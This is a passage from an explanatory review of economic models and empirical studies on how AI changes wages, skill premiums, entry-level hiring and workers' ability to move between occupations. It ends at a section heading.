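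In the model, a worker has to do every task in her occupation that machines don't do, including the ones she is bad at. Her pay depends on the weighted average of the logarithms of her skills at those tasks. This is the version of Lazear's formula in which skills multiply instead of adding.

Suppose a junior lawyer spends 20 per cent of her time reviewing documents and the rest on three other tasks, with weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If software takes over the review, the other weights grow in proportion to 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. The change in the logarithm of her pay is then

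occupation-wide effect + 0.2 × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at reviewing documents)

The occupation-wide effect, which is the same for all junior lawyers, combines the gain from cheaper production, the loss from needing less human work and any change in the price of legal services. The rest of the effect depends on each lawyer's strengths. A lawyer who is 50 per cent more productive at reviewing documents than at her other work loses about 8 per cent, while a colleague with the opposite strengths gains about 8 per cent.

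To apply this to real workers, Freund and Mann needed to know how good each person is at each task. No survey records this, so they inferred it from careers. The 2025 version illustrates the method with economists, who write and code, and software engineers, who only code. To simplify, suppose economists split their time equally between the two tasks and nothing else affects pay. A worker whose log wage is 3.0 as a software engineer and 3.4 as an economist must then have a coding skill of 3.0 and a writing skill of 3.8. If she has only worked as an economist, her choice of occupation is still evidence of her skills, because a much better coder would probably have gone into software.

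Freund and Mann applied this reasoning to survey data on the jobs and wages of 6,033 Americans between 1979 and 2018. They sorted about 19,000 descriptions of work from O*NET, a US government database of occupations, into 38 kinds of task. They then used a language model to estimate how people in 93 occupation groups divide their time among these kinds of task. Finally, they assumed that machines take over whatever share of each kind of task an earlier study had rated fully automatable by language models.

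Moderate exposure raises pay on average in this scenario, and high exposure lowers it. In a slightly exposed occupation, AI mostly takes over side duties, so people can spend more time on the work they chose the job for, while in a highly exposed one AI takes over that work. This pattern disappeared when Freund and Mann held the task weights fixed.

People in the same occupation fare very differently when it is highly exposed to AI. One secretary may have entered the job because she was quick with records, and another because she was good with callers and at organising other people. AI takes over most of the work the first was good at and gives the second more time for the work she does best. Outsiders who are good with people but slow with records can also gain by moving into the occupation.

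Many workers who lose pay have no good alternative occupation. Among those who stay in their occupation and lose pay, the model predicts that pay in their best and second-best alternatives falls too. Those alternatives are attractive because they use similar skills, so AI takes over similar tasks there. Freund and Mann's slides from June 2026 are inconsistent about who loses most. One puts the largest losses among people who stay in highly exposed occupations, and another among those who leave.

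Across the whole workforce, the returns to social skills and to manual skills in work that is hard to make routine rise, while the return to analytical skills falls. Freund and Mann also find that low earners gain more than high earners, but the average change is no more than about 3 per cent at any level of pay.

The best evidence for the model is that it reproduces past changes in the labour market. When Freund and Mann replaced the pre-2000 task weights with post-2000 ones, the model generated the rise in the return to social skills that other researchers had measured, and the growth of employment at the top and bottom of the pay scale. Its main weakness for judging specific skills is that nothing hinders workers from changing occupation, so they move more often than real workers do. Freund and Mann acknowledge in the 2025 version that their method may therefore attribute a narrow set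 of skills to workers who are only reluctant to move. The model also treats skills as fixed, so nobody retrains.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

Workers in Freund and Mann's model are good at different things. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) instead ranks tasks on a single scale, by how much expertise they require. Workers can do tasks that require less expertise than they have, but not tasks that require more.

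Suppose an occupation consists of four equally important tasks, one requiring expertise of 8 and the others 4, so the average is 5. If a machine takes over the expert task, the average falls to 4, more people can do the job, and competition pushes down pay. If it takes over one of the others, the average rises to 5.3, fewer people qualify, and pay goes up. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) use a loss of the same size, a quarter of the tasks, to show that losing expert tasks raises employment and leaves wages flat or lower, while losing inexpert tasks raises wages and leaves employment flat or lower.

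Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left with problem-solving and decisions that require training, while inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing goods. Autor and Thompson predicted that accounting clerks' wages would rise and their employment would fall, and that the reverse would happen to inventory clerks. MIT Sloan reports that employment of inventory clerks more than doubled while their real wages fell 13 per cent.

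An occupation's average wage is a poor guide to what happened to the people who trained for it, because the people in the occupation change. Suppose 100 inventory clerks earn $20 an hour, and easier work lets 100 more people join at $15. The average falls by 12.5 per cent, although no existing clerk has taken a pay cut and the newcomers may have earned less before. The average can also rise because the least expert workers have left.

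By this account, automating an expert task and simplifying it have much the same effect, since both lower the expertise that the job requires. But an expert whose task is automated no longer practises it, while one whose task becomes easier still does it, alongside people who previously could not.

### How much simplification could narrow pay

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, modelled three effects of AI on work. Automation passes a task to machines. Augmentation makes everyone who does a task more productive by the same proportion. Simplification lowers the skill that a task requires, which helps only workers who fell short of the earlier requirement.

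They used test scores from the same American survey as Freund and Mann to measure each worker's manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. Skills and requirements share a scale from 1 to 7. A worker who falls short of a requirement by *g* steps produces exp(−0.044*g*²) times what she otherwise would, so a large gap reduces output far more than a small one. The table shows what happens on a single task when AI lowers one requirement by one step, the most common change in their main scenario.

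| Worker's shortfall before AI | Output lost before | Output lost after | Gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 step | 4% | 0% | 4.5% |
| 2 steps | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 steps | 33% | 16% | 25% |

Althoff and Reichardt simulated slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers about 25 per cent of their time on average and can do 22 per cent of tasks by itself. Average wages rise by 27.6 per cent. Augmentation adds about 22 points and automation 8, while simplification subtracts 3.

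Inequality falls in all three scenarios. The 90–10 ratio, the wage of someone near the top of the pay scale divided by that of someone near the bottom, falls by 13 per cent with slow progress, 24 per cent with moderate progress and 33 per cent with rapid progress. Simplification accounts for nearly all of the fall. With only automation and augmentation, inequality would rise slightly.

When AI simplifies work, average wages fall because people learn by doing work that is a little too hard for them. They learn less from easier work, and verbal and technical skills decline most. A beginner in the model gains from easier work today but loses some of the skill she would have had in ten years. Singh and colleagues described a similar loss of practice, but in their paper the firm decided how much of the work to keep giving the beginner.

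Returns fall for every kind of skill, and they fall most for verbal skill. Manual and mathematical skills keep much of their value. Althoff and Reichardt applied these results to degree subjects and found that mechanics, engineering and architecture gain relative to others, while law, political science and philosophy lose. In the moderate scenario, nearly everyone is better off over a lifetime, even after accounting for the cost of changing occupation. Gains vary most among older workers, who have less time to recover from having chosen the wrong skills.

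Three occupations show how the effects combine:

- **Telemarketers.** AI can do all 12 of their tasks, so the model predicts that employment in their occupation group falls sharply. Simplification hardly matters.
- **Management analysts.** Simplification attracts more people and automation removes work. Employment falls by 3 per cent and wages stay flat while other wages rise.
- **Radiologists.** Simplification brings more people into their group of health occupations and holds back pay, while automation affects few of the tasks. Employment in the group grows by 11 per cent.

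The case of radiologists also shows that forecasts about automation can be wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, urged medical schools to stop training radiologists and predicted that AI would replace them within five years. Compared with all US workers, from 2016 to 2024 their employment grew faster, by 23 per cent against about 10 per cent, but their wages grew more slowly, by 30 per cent against 37 per cent. Althoff and Reichardt note that this pattern resembles their own prediction. But the comparison is only rough, because most of those years came before generative AI, and ageing patients or a growing use of scans could also have raised demand for radiologists.

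All these results assume that everyone adopts AI. In a second version, Althoff and Reichardt made adoption cost 28 per cent of output for workers with the least learning ability and 22 per cent for those with the most. The 90–10 ratio then fell by 15 per cent instead of 24, and the gain in average wages shrank from 27.6 per cent to 0.3 because the cost of adoption offset most of it. They inferred these costs from how few people used AI at work in 2024, which counts people who had simply not got round to using it as people for whom it was too expensive. Costs have probably fallen since, which would restore much of the average gain.

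### Lower barriers, higher productivity

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) uses many of the same elements but reaches a less equal result. It extends Autor and Thompson's idea to generative AI. In its model, people can work only in occupations whose expertise requirement they meet. AI lowers that requirement by taking over expert tasks and by helping people with the tasks that remain. For example, a nurse practitioner might carry out parts of a diagnosis that previously needed a physician, and a paralegal might produce documents that previously needed an attorney.

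AI also makes workers more productive, which raises demand for them. Each occupation's wage therefore depends on how much productivity rises relative to the supply of qualified people. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated both increases for 923 US occupations.

The time saved by AI rises almost steadily with expertise. The number of newly qualified people also rises, but drops sharply for the most expert occupations. Very few workers are just below the requirement for becoming a surgeon, for example, so even a large reduction in that requirement would let few of them in. Top occupations therefore become more productive with little new competition. Upper-middle occupations get both the productivity gain and more competition, while the lowest-paid workers gain indirectly because some of their competitors move up. On balance, wage gaps between occupations widen.

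Hosseini and Lichtinger then built a second version of their model in which workers must retrain to change occupation. A language model estimated how long each move would take, so moving from nursing to medicine is much easier than moving from nursing to law. Unlike the skill-distance formula, these estimates allow a move to be harder in one direction than in the other. Lower retraining costs alone reduce wage inequality between occupations by about 9 per cent, and 80 per cent of that reduction occurs within nine years. The two versions' results are compatible because the second leaves out the productivity gains that made inequality rise in the first.

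Regulation can keep workers out of a job even when technology lowers the skill it requires. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that required expertise depends on regulation as well as technology. If only a licensed physician may sign a diagnosis, a nurse practitioner with an excellent AI system still cannot compete for the physician's job. A licence therefore gives a specialist some protection when technology simplifies the work, for as long as the law stays the same.

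### Why the projections disagree

| | Freund and Mann | Althoff and Reichardt | Hosseini and Lichtinger, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI does | Takes over tasks | Takes over, speeds up and simplifies tasks | Speeds up work and lowers the expertise required |
| Workers' skills | 38 kinds, fixed | 5 kinds, learned at work | One scale of expertise, fixed |
| Changing occupation | Free | Costs as much as a 29% wage cut | Possible only with enough expertise |
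| Inequality measured | Among all workers | Among all workers | Between occupations |
| Result | Falls slightly | 90–10 ratio falls by 13–33% | Rises |

The models differ most directly on social skills. Freund and Mann find that the return to these skills rises because language models take over other tasks, leaving more time for dealing with people. Althoff and Reichardt find that it falls because AI also helps people with weak social skills do this work better. The disagreement is about how much of a job's social work, such as calming an angry client, a worker without the skill can do with AI.

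Simplification also explains most of the disagreement over inequality. Althoff and Reichardt support it with experiments in which less skilled workers gained more from AI than more skilled colleagues. Those experiments mostly compare people who already do the same kind of work, so they are good evidence that AI narrows gaps within an occupation but much weaker evidence on whether it helps outsiders enter one. Novice and expert customer-service agents have both already been hired and trained for the job, unlike a dairy technologist.

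Even when automation simplifies work, its effect on wages depends on who gets the productivity gains. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, when an occupation becomes more productive, its work also becomes cheaper, which cancels much of the effect on its relative wages. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that time savings in expert occupations outweigh the effect of lower barriers. However, they leave out changes in pay within occupations, which account for much of the narrowing of pay gaps in Althoff and Reichardt's model.

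The three models share weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All of them rely on language models to rate tasks, and Freund and Mann's measure of automation dates from a 2024 study of earlier systems, so it probably understates what AI can now do. None includes unemployment, so a worker in these models who loses her job immediately finds another, though perhaps at lower pay. The research on layoffs found that workers with specific skills are out of work for longer, so the models probably understate their losses.

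All three also assume that tasks stay in the same jobs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) lets the firm choose which tasks to combine into one job. Two specialists lose time handing work to each other, but one worker who does both tasks must be paid for both skills the whole time. Suppose each task takes two hours and requires a skill that costs $30 an hour. Two specialists cost $120, and one worker with both skills costs $60 an hour for four hours, or $240, so the firm combines the tasks only if handovers would cost more than $120. If AI cuts the skill cost of one task to $10 an hour, the specialists cost $80 and the combined job $160, so that threshold falls to $80. But handovers may also become cheaper, because a less skilled worker's time costs less.

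A specialist's prospects therefore depend on what her employer does with the time that AI frees. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes research by Garicano, Li and Wu in which AI narrows the human job by taking over a task that is easy to separate, but leaves the job whole when its tasks depend closely on each other. In the two-skill example, if AI took over most of the A work, an employer might give the specialist the remaining A work from three other jobs, and her weight on A would hardly change. There would be fewer such jobs, so some A-specialists would keep their pay and others would lose their jobs.

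### What has happened so far

The wage figures from these models are projections of AI's effects under stated assumptions. There is less observed evidence so far, and most of it concerns job advertisements.

Althoff and Reichardt scored US job advertisements by how many profession-specific words they contain. Before 2022, scores in occupations that they expected AI to simplify followed the same trend as in others. Afterwards the language in those occupations' advertisements became less specialised, and by early 2026 an occupation with one standard deviation more predicted simplification had a score that had fallen 0.4 standard deviations relative to others. This is consistent with AI simplifying the work, but the change could also come from employers writing advertisements with AI or hiring for different kinds of post within the same occupation.

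Advertised pay gives a more direct test of whether it matters which tasks AI takes over. Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) studied job postings in 39 countries before and after the release of ChatGPT. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's account of the study, advertised wages rose where automation raised the expertise a job required, but not where automation lowered it. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes the rise over two and a half years as slight. Employers also advertised fewer jobs in exposed occupations.

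These results agree with Autor and Thompson on the direction of the effect when AI removes the easier tasks. They give less support to the prediction that wages fall when AI removes the expert tasks, because advertised wages did not rise in those cases but the summary reports no fall. Advertisements also show only what employers offer new staff, so they leave out an A-specialist who keeps her job at lower pay or leaves for the 0.50 she can earn elsewhere.

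## Whether AI favours general or specific skills

What AI does to work can support either of two opposite conclusions about which kind of skill is safer to hold. The case for general skills runs as follows:

1. AI makes it harder to predict which jobs and occupations will last, so a worker is more likely to have to move.
2. A worker who moves keeps most of the value of her general skills and loses much of the value of her specific ones.
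3. AI does not lower the pay for general skills by enough to cancel this advantage.
4. General skills are therefore safer.

The case for specific skills starts from what AI is good at:

1. Generative AI learned from an enormous amount of written material, so it supplies written-down knowledge cheaply.
2. Much of that knowledge is general. What people know about one firm, one client or one craft is mostly private, or nobody has written it down.
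3. When one input becomes cheap, people who supply only that input earn less, and whatever employers need alongside it becomes more valuable.
4. Workers receive part of the extra value as pay.
5. Specific skills are therefore safer.

The claim that workers receive part of the extra value is the easiest to doubt. The worker in the earlier example produces 130 at her own firm, earns 115 and could earn 100 elsewhere. If AI raises her output there to 150 but her outside offers stay at 100, her employer does not have to pay her more.

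The two arguments can also both be right, because one is mainly about the risk of moving and the other about the price of skills. In the earlier example, the specific bundle paid 110, or 80 after a forced move, and the general bundle paid 100, or 95 after a forced move. Their expected wages were equal when the probability of a forced move was 0.4. Suppose AI lowers both of the general worker's wages by 10 and the specific worker's wage after a move by 5. The break-even probability rises to 0.67, which favours specific skills. But if AI also raises the probability of a forced move from 0.2 to 0.7, the general bundle becomes better.

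The two sides may also mean different things by general skills. The argument that AI favours general skills is strongest for reasoning, dealing with people and learning new things. The argument that it favours specific skills is mostly that AI can produce textbook facts, standard procedures and fluent writing on request.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, distinguish two kinds of knowledge that AI may affect differently. Codified knowledge is formal, standardised and documented, so people can learn it from courses, textbooks or written procedures. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentoring and repeated experience of real situations. Either kind can be general or specific.

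| | Codified | Tacit |
|---|---|---|
| General | Grammar, statistics, the rules of a common programming language | Calming an angry person, sensing that a figure must be wrong |
| Occupation-specific | Building regulations | A carpenter's feel for how timber will behave |
| Firm-specific | The staff manual, clients' contracts | Knowing which client complains before every renewal and then renews |

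The argument that AI favours specific skills is better understood as an argument that it favours tacit skills, which are hard to write down. AI can supply the law that an apprentice has memorised for her trade, although that knowledge is specific, but it may not be able to supply a good mediator's general skill. The contents of a staff manual fall in between, because AI models don't learn them from public text but an employer can quickly provide them.

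### Young workers in exposed occupations

People who have just finished studying have mostly codified knowledge. If AI replaces codified knowledge, demand for beginners should fall before demand for experienced staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in ADP's payroll records for US firms. They followed the same firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left their employment in the two most exposed groups 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and at ages 35 to 49 employment in the two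 most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, even as young workers became less likely to leave their jobs. The gap also depended on how people use AI. Using records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, the economists separated occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment growth for the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower where the handing over of tasks was one standard deviation higher, and this difference shrank steadily with age. Working with AI was associated with about 2 points faster growth for people in their forties.

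They also tested the idea about codified and tacit knowledge. They rated an occupation's codified knowledge mainly by the education it requires, and its tacit knowledge mainly by the required experience and on-the-job training. Entry-level employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. After they controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, only the result for tacit knowledge remained statistically significant.

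### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

AI was not the only change in these years that could have reduced job openings. According to Lodefalk (2026), a widely shared chart shows US job openings falling by more than 30 per cent after November 2022 while share prices rose by more than 70 per cent, and some suspect AI is the cause. But interest rates had started to rise eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic.

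Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth. This gap did not change when they separately adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and excluded computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they excluded technology firms.

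Overhiring explains part of the longer pattern. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic, then lost about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 left exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, which a correction for overhiring alone should not have done.

Remote work is harder to rule out. It might make firms reluctant to hire beginners, who learn by sitting near colleagues. It explains little of the apparent effect of AI in the payroll data, but Lambert and Schindler found that it explains a good deal of the effect in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements.

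Adjusting for education weakens the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 points to 9 and was only borderline significant. Perhaps AI replaces the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Or something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The case for specific skills depends on the first explanation, but these data cannot show which one is right.

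The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and those 2 points could be due to chance. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. The evidence for a fall in entry-level jobs is therefore reasonably good for office work but weak for the whole economy.

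### Firms that adopted AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations. Its May 2026 revision uses LinkedIn profiles of 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up under 4 per cent of the firms but had about 16 per cent of the jobs.

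Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters by about 9 per cent relative to the other firms within six quarters. The fall was concentrated in occupations with high AI exposure. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years, and that trend did not change.

Slower hiring again explains the fall. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter than they would have if their hiring had followed the trend at other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a reduction of about 80 per cent, but they divide by average hiring across all firms. Adopters are much larger than the average firm and presumably hire more, so the true percentage is probably considerably smaller.

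Some of their tests deal with rival explanations better than the payroll study can. They compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of any shock that hit the whole firm. They also allowed juniors and seniors in each industry to follow separate trends, which removes much of the effect of the technology sector's boom and bust. Before 2022, they found, adopters had not cut junior jobs more than other firms had after unexpected rises in interest rates.

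Junior employment started to fall in early 2023, even though few firms could have automated much by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over, and that the fall may prove temporary if firms overestimated AI. The payroll data are evidence against a quick reversal, because the gap for young workers was still widening in June 2026.

They also used a language model to identify the tasks in job advertisements. Tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' advertisements for juniors, relative to other firms', though the estimate is only marginally significant. These tasks did not become rarer in advertisements for seniors. Tasks typical of seniors did not start to appear in junior jobs either, although firms should have begun giving beginners some of that work if AI were making experience unnecessary.

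### Experience of what?

Both studies classify people by age or rank, and neither measures what they know. A worker of 45 knows more about her firm than a beginner does, but she also knows more about her occupation and has had more practice working with people. Her employer has already paid to hire and train her, which in Oi's theory protects her from layoff with or without AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that real base pay for workers who stayed with their employer grew more slowly in jobs exposed to AI than in less exposed jobs, while starting pay for older new hires grew slightly faster. If AI had made knowledge of a particular firm more valuable, stayers' pay should have grown faster in exposed jobs. New hires have no inside knowledge of the firm, so employers seem to be paying a little more for experience that workers can take to another firm. These differences are small, and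 base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, but they fit a rise in the value of occupation-specific or general experience better than a rise in the value of firm-specific skill.

Experience also seems to protect some workers less than others. Among occupations with few college graduates, employment in those exposed to AI fell behind for workers up to age 30, not just the youngest.

This evidence is discouraging for beginners even if employers want tacit knowledge, because beginners can gain that knowledge only by being hired, and firms are hiring fewer of them.

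### Who owns knowledge of the firm

The most direct evidence that AI works well with firm-specific knowledge comes from Babina, He and Jiang's *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (2026). They measured firms' investment in AI by their employment of people with AI skills, and found that this investment was associated with faster productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. Between 2018 and 2024, productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster at public companies that increased their investment by one standard deviation more, according to the University of Maryland's *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*. The gains built up over several years.

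Babina and colleagues trace these gains to organisation capital, the lasting, firm-specific knowledge a company acquires by doing its work. They measured it from the job descriptions of the firms' workers. Productivity grew where the people with AI skills were building this knowledge, and grew most at firms that started with little of it. Firms that were about to do well may have invested more in AI, so this does not prove that AI caused the growth.

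Even if it did, the result would support only half the case for specific skills. Organisation capital sits in a company's systems, data and procedures, and the University of Maryland lists systems that "codify proprietary knowledge" among the uses of AI that create the most value. If an AI project records what a clerk knows about how bookings go wrong on her employer's own system, the firm becomes more productive and she becomes easier to replace. In Becker's terms, the firm paid her 115 instead of 100 because a newcomer could not produce 130. If a newcomer with the AI system can, the firm has no reason to pay her more than 100.

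### Recording what experienced workers know

Employers can already record some tacit knowledge this way. A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, summarised in *Verified, not generated* (2026), looked at an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer-support agents. It passed their practices on to novices, whose productivity rose most, without anyone having to write a manual. Tacit knowledge is therefore safest from AI where the work leaves no record, as with a carpenter's handwork or a conversation in a corridor.

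Other evidence also suggests that experience does not guarantee protection from automation. *AI's Dual Impact on Labor Markets* (Valdes-Bobes, 2025), an unfinished draft, found that US jobs requiring more experience were somewhat more exposed to automation.

Recording a firm's knowledge need not make its specialists redundant, however. WRKdefined summarises a randomised experiment that tested AI systems customised with a firm's own knowledge on 316 employees in 42 teams. The AI made employees more central to the networks through which colleagues share knowledge. Colleagues sought out specialists more, while generalists gained more in productivity. Perhaps people who could get simple answers from the AI had better questions to bring to the specialists. The summary does not mention pay, so it is unclear whether specialists also earned more. WRKdefined also warns managers about overloaded networks,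 so some specialists may just have had more interruptions.

### Working outside one's field

If AI let anyone do anyone else's job, specific skills would lose their premium, and workers would lose little by leaving an occupation. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues tested how far AI makes this possible in an experiment at IG Group, a British financial technology firm (*The GenAI Wall Effect*, 2025).

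Of the 78 participants, 12 were web analysts who regularly wrote articles for IG's website. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who knew roughly what the analysts did but did not write articles. The remaining 40 were software developers and data scientists with no background in either field. Everyone planned and then wrote an article, and the researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tool. IG executives graded the work from 1 to 5. The table combines average grades from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) and Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026).

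| | Planning, without AI | Planning, with AI | Writing, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, the analysts, marketing specialists and technology specialists planned about equally well. In writing, the marketing specialists caught up with the analysts, but the technology specialists scored about 3.4 with or without AI. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

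*Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) explains it using interviews with participants. The technology specialists edited the AI's drafts as if they were technical documents. They cut the sales language, shortened the articles so much that search engines would rank them lower, and deleted the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". The marketing specialists had never written such articles either, but they could tell a good one from a bad one.

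AI did save the technology specialists time. Across all participants, it cut average writing time from 87 minutes to 22 and planning time from 63 minutes to 23, according to Rand. An employer who cares more about cost than quality might therefore still give the work to outsiders.

The experiment does not clearly support either side. The analysts' practice at writing articles is the kind of craft knowledge that should have gained value, but it no longer set them apart from the marketing staff. Understanding the field still mattered, and this is not a general skill, since able and technically skilled people lacked it. AI made moves between occupations easier when the skill distance was short, but helped much less when it was long.

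The sample is too small to be strong evidence. Only some of the 12 analysts had AI, so the near-tie between analysts and marketing specialists depends on a few people. All the participants also worked for the same company, so the experiment measured distance between occupations but could not show what someone from outside the firm would have missed.

The study also dates from 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since then. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as models improve. If AI drafts needed no editing, the technology specialists would no longer be at a disadvantage, because their poor judgement would not affect the article.

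*Verified, not generated* finds the same pattern in other experiments. AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers when it supplied knowledge the weaker ones lacked, or when its output was reliable for the task. It widened the gap, or harmed performance, when users had to decide what to accept. For example, consultants using AI on a problem beyond its abilities were less likely to reach the right answer than those working without it. Specific knowledge therefore protects workers mainly on tasks where someone still has to check the output, and more reliable AI leaves fewer such tasks.

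### Writing, reasoning, social skill and learning

Fluent writing has the weakest prospects of the general skills. Noy and Zhang found in 2023 that ChatGPT narrowed differences in professional writing by helping less able writers more. The IG experiment and Althoff and Reichardt's projection that the return to verbal skill will fall most also support this view. Fluent sentences are no longer scarce, but writers can still earn a premium for knowing what a piece should achieve.

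Less expectedly, deductive reasoning was the job requirement most exposed to AI in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026), while physical abilities such as dynamic strength were among the least exposed. The paper studied how the abilities, skills and knowledge that US occupations require changed between 2011 and 2025, using the O*NET database, which rates about 120 of these for each occupation. It measured each requirement by multiplying the level of proficiency a job needs by its importance to the job. It measured exposure by matching 383 tests of AI performance to the O*NET descriptions by similarity of wording.

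Within an occupation, the requirements most exposed to AI tended to rise more than the others. But total requirements fell in occupations that were more exposed overall, which Cantarella and colleagues interpret as a narrower range of abilities and a form of deskilling. For example, suppose a job requires 50 points of reasoning, its most exposed ability, and 30 points each of four other abilities. If reasoning rises to 55 and the others fall to 27 each, the total falls from 170 to 163.

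If employers could use AI for reasoning, they should ask for less of it from workers, but by this measure they ask for more. A narrower job that relies on reasoning is not necessarily more specific, because nearly every other job uses reasoning too. A fall in total skill requirements could also mean that requirements are slightly lower across the board, not that jobs use a narrower range of skills.

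These are also associations over fourteen years, most of which came before generative AI. The AI scores cover only 2023 to 2025, so the study relates recent AI progress to changes that had partly happened already. Under Cantarella and colleagues' alternative measure, which counts publications about AI, stamina is the most exposed ability, so the two measures clearly capture different things.

The evidence on social skill is as divided as the projections of its return. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that tacit knowledge went with faster employment growth for experienced workers. Their measure includes resolving conflicts and coaching others, but it also includes mechanical knowledge, so it cannot show what social skill contributed. By contrast, *Verified, not generated* reports that inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. Selling by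 text takes some social skill, and AI evidently supplied some of what those beginners lacked. Face-to-face work may be different, but none of these studies tested it.

The ability to learn should become more valuable if people have to change jobs more often. AI makes it easy to get an explanation of almost anything, but it can also get in the way of learning. In an experiment by Bastani and co-authors, also summarised in *Verified, not generated*, students with unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 could get answers without working through the problems, and learned less. None of these studies estimates how much employers pay for the ability to learn, so the claim that it is the safest general skill so far rests only on reasoning about future job changes.

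## Whether workers in jobs exposed to AI can move

AI exposure scores rate each job separately. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* points out that this ignores which other jobs a worker could take if they had to leave, and whether AI threatens those jobs too.

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure US workers' adaptive capacity, meaning their ability to move from a lost job into new work with as little harm as possible. They scored 356 occupations, which cover 95.9 per cent of the US workforce, on four characteristics. The table includes some of the earlier research they drew on.

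| Part of the index | What it measures | Why it should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | The typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt | People with savings can search for longer |
| Skill transferability | Average similarity between the skills of this occupation and those of all others | Earnings losses after displacement are 1 to 4 per cent smaller for every 10 points of transferability |
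| Local density | Workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work | In Sweden, displaced workers lost more in sparsely populated areas |
| Age | The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score | Displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44 |

Manning and Aguirre put the four parts on a common scale, gave them equal weight and ranked the occupations by the average. A score of 22 means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than 22 per cent of US workers.

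### How skills enter the index

Skill transferability is almost the opposite of specificity, because it averages an occupation's similarity to all jobs instead of its distance from them. Manning and Aguirre also give more weight to occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow:

transferability of *a* = Σ similarity(*a*, *b*) × jobs in *b* × (1 + growth in *b*) ÷ Σ jobs in *b* × (1 + growth in *b*)

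In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of jobs are for bookkeepers, 50 per cent for bank clerks and 20 per cent for mechanics, the bookkeeper's specificity is 0.15, so her transferability without the growth terms is 0.85. If forecasters expected half the jobs for bookkeepers and bank clerks to disappear, including the growth terms would lower her transferability only to 0.78. The formula averages over the remaining jobs, so a large fall in their number hardly affects the result.

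The density measure is also only a rough guide to market thickness, because it counts all workers in an area, while thickness depends on suitable jobs. A dairy technologist in a large city, for example, lives in a dense labour market but may find no dairy there.

Skills also make up only a quarter of the score, so an occupation whose skills transfer unusually badly can still rank near the middle if its workers have unusually large savings. The index therefore measures how well people could cope with losing a job, not just whether they could use their skills in another one.

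### Exposed workers who are badly placed

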